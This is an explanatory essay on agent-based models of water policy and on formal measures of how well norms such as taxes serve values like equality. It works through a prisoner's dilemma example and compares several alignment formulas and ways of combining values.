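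The comparison therefore provides little evidence for the four profiles. The modellers assigned each profile to 25% of the initial population, without regard to income or housing. Household sizes and incomes, however, come from official statistics. Income per family member is around €1,000 a month in these data, against around €2,000 in the earlier study, so water bills take up a larger share of simulated incomes.

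Vidal Lamolla and colleagues later used the same profiles to study time-of-day prices. In their simulation of a Spanish municipality, domestic water use fell by 17.2% overall and by 25.0% in low-income households. Before introducing the tariff, a city would want to know whether the larger reduction means that poorer households respond more efficiently to prices or that they are going without water they need.

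### How to test a policy simulation

Perelló-Moragues and colleagues quote a definition of prediction as the ability to reliably anticipate data "not currently known to a useful degree of accuracy", so reproducing known data does not count. None of the three models has passed a test of this kind. The irrigation model comes closest, because it reproduces the timing of the pauses in adoption as well as the overall trend.

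An earlier paper, *An agent-based model for domestic water management in Valladolid metropolitan area*, also combines household water use with the spread of technologies and opinions, and uses data from a real Spanish city. Another earlier paper, *Modelling domestic water demand*, describes a model of how households respond to measures for reducing demand, with a major drought in Athens as its test case. A drought is a good test because the authorities introduce measures on known dates and the utility records demand. The Barcelona model could be tested in a similar way if researchers fixed its settings using data from before a drought and then compared its results with what households did.

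This would still leave the values uncertain, since different mixes of profiles could produce the same total demand. A survey could address this directly by measuring the values of real households and recording whether they shortened their showers or bought new appliances. Modellers could then check whether values predict these choices better than income and housing alone. If they do not, the profiles add complexity without making the model more accurate.

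Language models offer another way to build simulated people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. The simulated answers matched the real ones 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. This suggests that interviews could replace the invented profiles in a water model. But answering a survey is different from paying a water bill or investing in drip irrigation, and the study did not test how a whole community changes over decades.

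Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025) are more sceptical in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, a review of simulations with language-model agents. They found that many studies judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour seemed believable, and argued that language models may make validation harder because their workings are opaque. The older method is easier to inspect. Perelló Moragues's thresholds are often arbitrary, but the thesis states them, so a critic can change the 50% rule for refusing to pay and check whether the deadlock still occurs.

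## Measuring how well a norm serves a value

A simulation can show that a new tariff lowers water use and raises some bills, but someone still has to judge whether the new tariff serves equality better than the old one. Sierra, Osman and colleagues first presented a formula for such comparisons at a workshop in 2019 and proposed it again in *Value alignment* (2021). Perelló-Moragues is the last of the paper's five authors, and the paper does not list what each contributed.

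The formula scores norms rather than agents because, Sierra and colleagues reason, norms govern behaviour, so a system's alignment with a value depends on the norms it follows. Other researchers use the term "value alignment" differently. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse and often shallow. They said another norm-based definition, by Serramia and colleagues, seemed far removed from the rest.

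### The definitions

Sierra and colleagues model the world as a set of possible states (S), a set of available actions (A) and a set of transitions between states (T). A transition (s, a, s′) means that action a takes the world from state s to state s′.

They represent a value as a preference between states. For an agent α and a value v, the function Prf(s, s′) gives a number from −1 to 1. A positive number means that α prefers s′ to s as far as v is concerned, and zero means that α likes them equally. The preference should depend only on facts that bear on the value. For equality between men and women, equal salaries and equal parental leave matter, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 does not.

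A norm changes the transitions between states, so the same action can lead to a different state. Without taxes, receiving a salary increases a worker's money by the full salary. Under a 20% income tax, the increase is only 80% of the salary.

A path is a sequence of transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. The alignment of norm n with value v, for agent α, is the average preference per transition over all the paths that are possible under the norm:

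Algn(n, v) = [Σₚ Σᵢ Prf(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)] / [Σₚ length(p)]

The outer sum covers every path p, and the inner sum covers every transition on that path. A positive result means the norm tends to lead to states that α prefers. Two norms can be compared by subtracting one's score from the other's.

Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling x paths at random, each with l transitions, and dividing the total preference by x · l.

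### Three taxes on the prisoner's dilemma

Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, α and β, each choose to cooperate or defect. The state of the world is the pair of totals (x, y) that the players have earned so far. One norm imposes no tax. An incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The last norm takes a third of every gain. The players keep these amounts in each round, with α's first:

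| Choices | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Only α defects | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Sierra and colleagues give four formulas for what α might mean by equality, which are easier to read using two quantities. The gap, g, is the difference between the players' totals divided by the larger total, so 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one player has everything. A player's growth, r, is the share of their new total that they earned in the latest round.

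| Reading | What α is supposed to prefer | Preference for a step |
|---|---|---|
| Equality first | More equal states | old g − new g |
| Equality without sacrifice | More equal states, if α's own gain is not lower | (1 − new g) · α's r |
| Gain without inequality | Higher personal gain, if equality is not lower | ½ (α's r − β's r) |
| Gain only | Higher personal gain, regardless of equality | α's r |

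They sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds for each combination of norm, reading and behaviour. Each player either always made the same choice or chose at random.

Under "equality first", the incremental tax ranked first whenever one player always made the same choice and the other played at random. No tax and the one-third tax tied for second. Under the two compromise readings, all three norms mostly tied, but the incremental tax ranked first when β always defected and α played at random. Under "gain only", with α always cooperating, no tax ranked first, followed by the one-third tax and then the incremental tax. When both players chose at random, all three norms tied under every reading.

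### One path worked by hand

A short calculation, not in the paper, shows where the ranking under "equality first" comes from. Suppose both players start with nothing and cooperate in the first round, and then only β defects in the second. When both players have nothing, the formula divides zero by zero, so the calculation treats the starting state as perfectly equal.

| Norm | Totals after round 1 | Totals after round 2 | Final gap | Preference for round 2 |
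|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6, 6 | 6, 15 | 9/15 = 0.6 | −0.6 |
| One-third tax | 4, 4 | 4, 10 | 6/10 = 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Incremental tax | 3, 3 | 3, 7 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | −0.57 |

The first round scores zero, so the average per transition is −0.3, −0.3 and about −0.29. The one-third tax makes no difference because it multiplies both totals by two thirds, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The incremental tax takes a larger share of the 9 than of the 6, so it narrows the gap slightly.

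Adding up this preference along a path also cancels the intermediate states, since (g₀ − g₁) + (g₁ − g₂) + … + (gₗ₋₁ − gₗ) equals g₀ − gₗ. If β alone defects in one round and α alone defects in the next, the steps score −1 and +1, so the temporary inequality doesn't affect the total. Someone who cares about equality would probably object to ignoring that inequality if each round lasted decades.

The game in this example starts with perfect equality, so no norm can score above zero. The differences between norms are also small. If α always cooperates and β defects in five of the ten rounds, the alignment is −0.06 without a tax and about −0.057 with the incremental tax. Sierra and colleagues report only the order of the norms, not how close their scores are.

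Some of the published rankings are hard to reconcile with the formulas. All four readings use ratios, so if the players start with nothing, the one-third tax should always tie with no tax. But the "gain only" results rank them differently, both when α always cooperates and when β always defects. A positive starting balance would produce this difference, but the paper does not mention one.

The tie under random play is also odd. Random play treats the players alike on average, but a single game usually ends unequally. By the "equality first" formula, the final gap averages about 0.28 without a tax and 0.23 with the incremental tax. That difference is larger than when α always cooperates (0.59 against 0.56), yet the paper ranks the incremental tax first in that case. These discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the individual rankings, though they do not affect the definitions.

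### Unlikely paths and strategic players

The formula gives every transition the same weight, however improbable. A safety rule that prevents a common accident could therefore get the same score as one that prevents a rare one. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving less weight to improbable paths. Their sampling method makes this fairly easy, because a simulation that chooses transitions with realistic probabilities will produce likely paths more often.

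Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restated the measure using Markov decision processes, standard models in which an action can lead to different states with known probabilities. In their example, a self-driving car that drives fast when safe has a 0.8 chance of becoming unsafe, and driving fast when unsafe has a 0.6 chance of causing an accident. Their formula still gives every path equal weight, however likely the path is. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, make more use of probabilities, with a model that can include the chance that someone who breaks a norm gets caught and punished.

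Another weakness is that a norm scores 0 if it keeps the world in the same state, whether that state is good or terrible. In the car example, Barez and Torr calculate a safety score of 0 for a norm of always driving slowly, even though the slow car stays safe throughout. A norm of driving fast when safe scores about −0.22.

A more serious limitation is that the players choose at random. If α and β wanted the most money in each round, each would do better by defecting under all three norms, whatever the other did. They would then earn equal amounts in every round, so the norms would score the same on equality. The incremental tax would also remove the usual benefit of mutual cooperation, since each player keeps 3 whether both cooperate or both defect. The tax's advantage in the published results therefore depends on the players behaving in ways that self-interested players would not.

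In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2020) let the players choose strategies. They define an alignment equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can improve their own alignment by changing only their own strategy. This corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, with alignment in place of payoffs. They also define a Pareto optimal alignment, in which nobody's alignment can rise without somebody else's falling.

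They measure equality with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For two players with totals a and b, the preference is 1 − 2|a − b|/(a + b). It depends only on the state each step leads to, so staying equal scores 1 in every round. The path worked by hand above, without a tax, would average about 0.57 on this scale instead of −0.3. The same events can therefore count as aligned under one reasonable formula for equality and misaligned under another.

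In one set of experiments, each player cooperated with a fixed probability. When both cared about equality, any pair of equal probabilities was an equilibrium, including the pair in which neither player ever cooperated. When both cared about personal gain, the only equilibrium was constant defection, although both would have done better by cooperating. Constant defection was also the equilibrium when one player cared about gain and the other about equality, because the first defected and the second could keep things equal only by defecting too.

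The results changed when α could react to earlier rounds. If α cared about equality, then in equilibrium β always cooperated, and α either copied β's last move or cooperated unless both had just defected. This held even when β cared only about gain. If α cared about gain, β never cooperated. Equality alone is therefore a weak reason to cooperate, because two equally poor players are still equal. But a player who responds to the other's moves can make cooperation worthwhile.

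Montes and Sierra included strategic players in their experiments but left taxes for future work. The original example has taxes, but no strategic players. Someone choosing a real tax would need both, because people change their behaviour in response to it.

### Where the preferences come from

Sierra and colleagues leave open how to derive the preference function from the facts that matter to a value, and their example shows why this is difficult. "Gain without inequality" is supposed to reward personal gain only if equality does not fall. If both players have 6 and then only α defects, the totals become 15 and 6. The gap rises from 0 to 0.6, yet the formula gives +0.3 because it rewards α for growing faster than β. A program using the formula would therefore reward an outcome that the description excludes.

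In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) define a value more systematically and precisely, as a taxonomy with an abstract concept such as fairness at the top, narrower concepts below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Each item has a measure of importance, which can change with the context.

One example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as a balance between giving and receiving help, since they wanted to avoid members who asked for help and never offered it. That definition did not suit volunteers who supported older people, because the older people mostly needed help and could not be expected to give it. For this community, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers.

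Osman and d'Inverno calculate alignment by multiplying how well a community satisfies each property by that property's importance and averaging the results. Suppose a community satisfies give and take to degree 0.5, with importance 1, and shared work to degree 0.9, with importance 0.5. Its alignment with fairness is (0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5)/2 = 0.475. The highest possible score with these weights is 0.75, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the weights.

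This method defines a value explicitly, which makes its meaning easier to inspect and mistakes easy to find. The printed formula for give and take, for example, presumably contains a slip. It divides requests for help by offers and gives a higher score as the ratio rises, so it favours members who ask for more than they offer, the opposite of what the single mothers wanted.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn the preferences instead. Experts compare pairs of action sequences and judge how much better one serves a value, and the method learns what the value means from these judgments. It then infers from an agent's choices how much weight the agent gives each value.

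They tested the method on simulated agents in two settings. A firefighter in a burning high-rise had to balance professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible). Drivers on part of Shanghai's road network chose routes based on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. In predicting which of two action sequences an agent would prefer, the learned models were more than 99% accurate for the firefighters and at least 95% accurate for the drivers.

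The method sometimes predicted well but inferred the wrong values. One type of driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method inferred weights of about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Drivers also used less fuel on faster roads, so a driver in a hurry and a driver who cared about the environment often took the same route. The Barcelona water model would have the same problem, because a household that takes shorter showers may want to save water or money. To tell these motives apart, a researcher would need to observe choices where they lead to different actions, such as when water is very cheap.

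The method also assumes that everyone in a society understands each value roughly the same way, which was not true of the two uHelp communities. The simulated agents acted on their values by design, but real people also act on habits and needs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real sequences of decisions.

### Combining values and people

The original measure applies to one agent and one value. Using it for a society requires combining preferences across several values and many people. Sierra and colleagues allow either to be done first. One can combine each person's preferences across values and then combine the results across people, or find the group's preferences for each value and then combine those across values. The order makes no difference with simple averages.

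With other methods, the order of aggregation can reverse the result. Suppose α scores a change 0.6 for security and −0.2 for privacy, while β scores it −0.2 for security and 0.6 for privacy. If each person first judges the change by the value it serves worst, both score it −0.2, so the group's average is −0.2 and it rejects the change. If the group first averages its members' scores for each value, security and privacy both get 0.2, so the worst score is 0.2 and the group accepts the change.

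Osman and d'Inverno set three conditions for combining the importance of values within a taxonomy. The order of the inputs should not matter, the result should equal the inputs when they are all the same, and raising an input should never lower the result. Both the average and the minimum satisfy these conditions, so they would not settle the disagreement above. Osman and d'Inverno leave open how a group should agree on a taxonomy, and suggest voting, negotiation or argument, depending on the setting.

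Even a simple weighted sum depends on the units used to measure each value. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight prefers the highway, which totals −5.4 against −5.6 for the city route. Measuring time in units half as long would double the efficiency scores, and the same weights would then favour the city route, with −9.2 against −9.6. Saying that efficiency is "twice as important" therefore means little unless people know how each value is measured.

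A ranking of values avoids some of these problems because it does not need exact weights. *Practical reasoning using values* (Teze, Perelló Moragues and colleagues, 2019) presents an approach to argumentation based on a hierarchy of values. The approach helps an agent choose actions and arrange them into plans that reflect its preferences. Its intended uses include designing a public policy and negotiating a package of employee benefits.

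Perelló Moragues suggests in the thesis that this kind of reasoning could help people negotiate over water. Farmers may want an unrestricted supply to protect their harvests, while environmental groups want limits to protect rivers. They could argue about whether a policy satisfies a value, how to define the value in practice, or whether to accept the results of a simulation. Each side can at least dispute the reasons in the other's argument, which it can't do with a single score. But if the farmers put productivity first and the environmentalists put the river first, they still have to agree on whose hierarchy should decide the policy.
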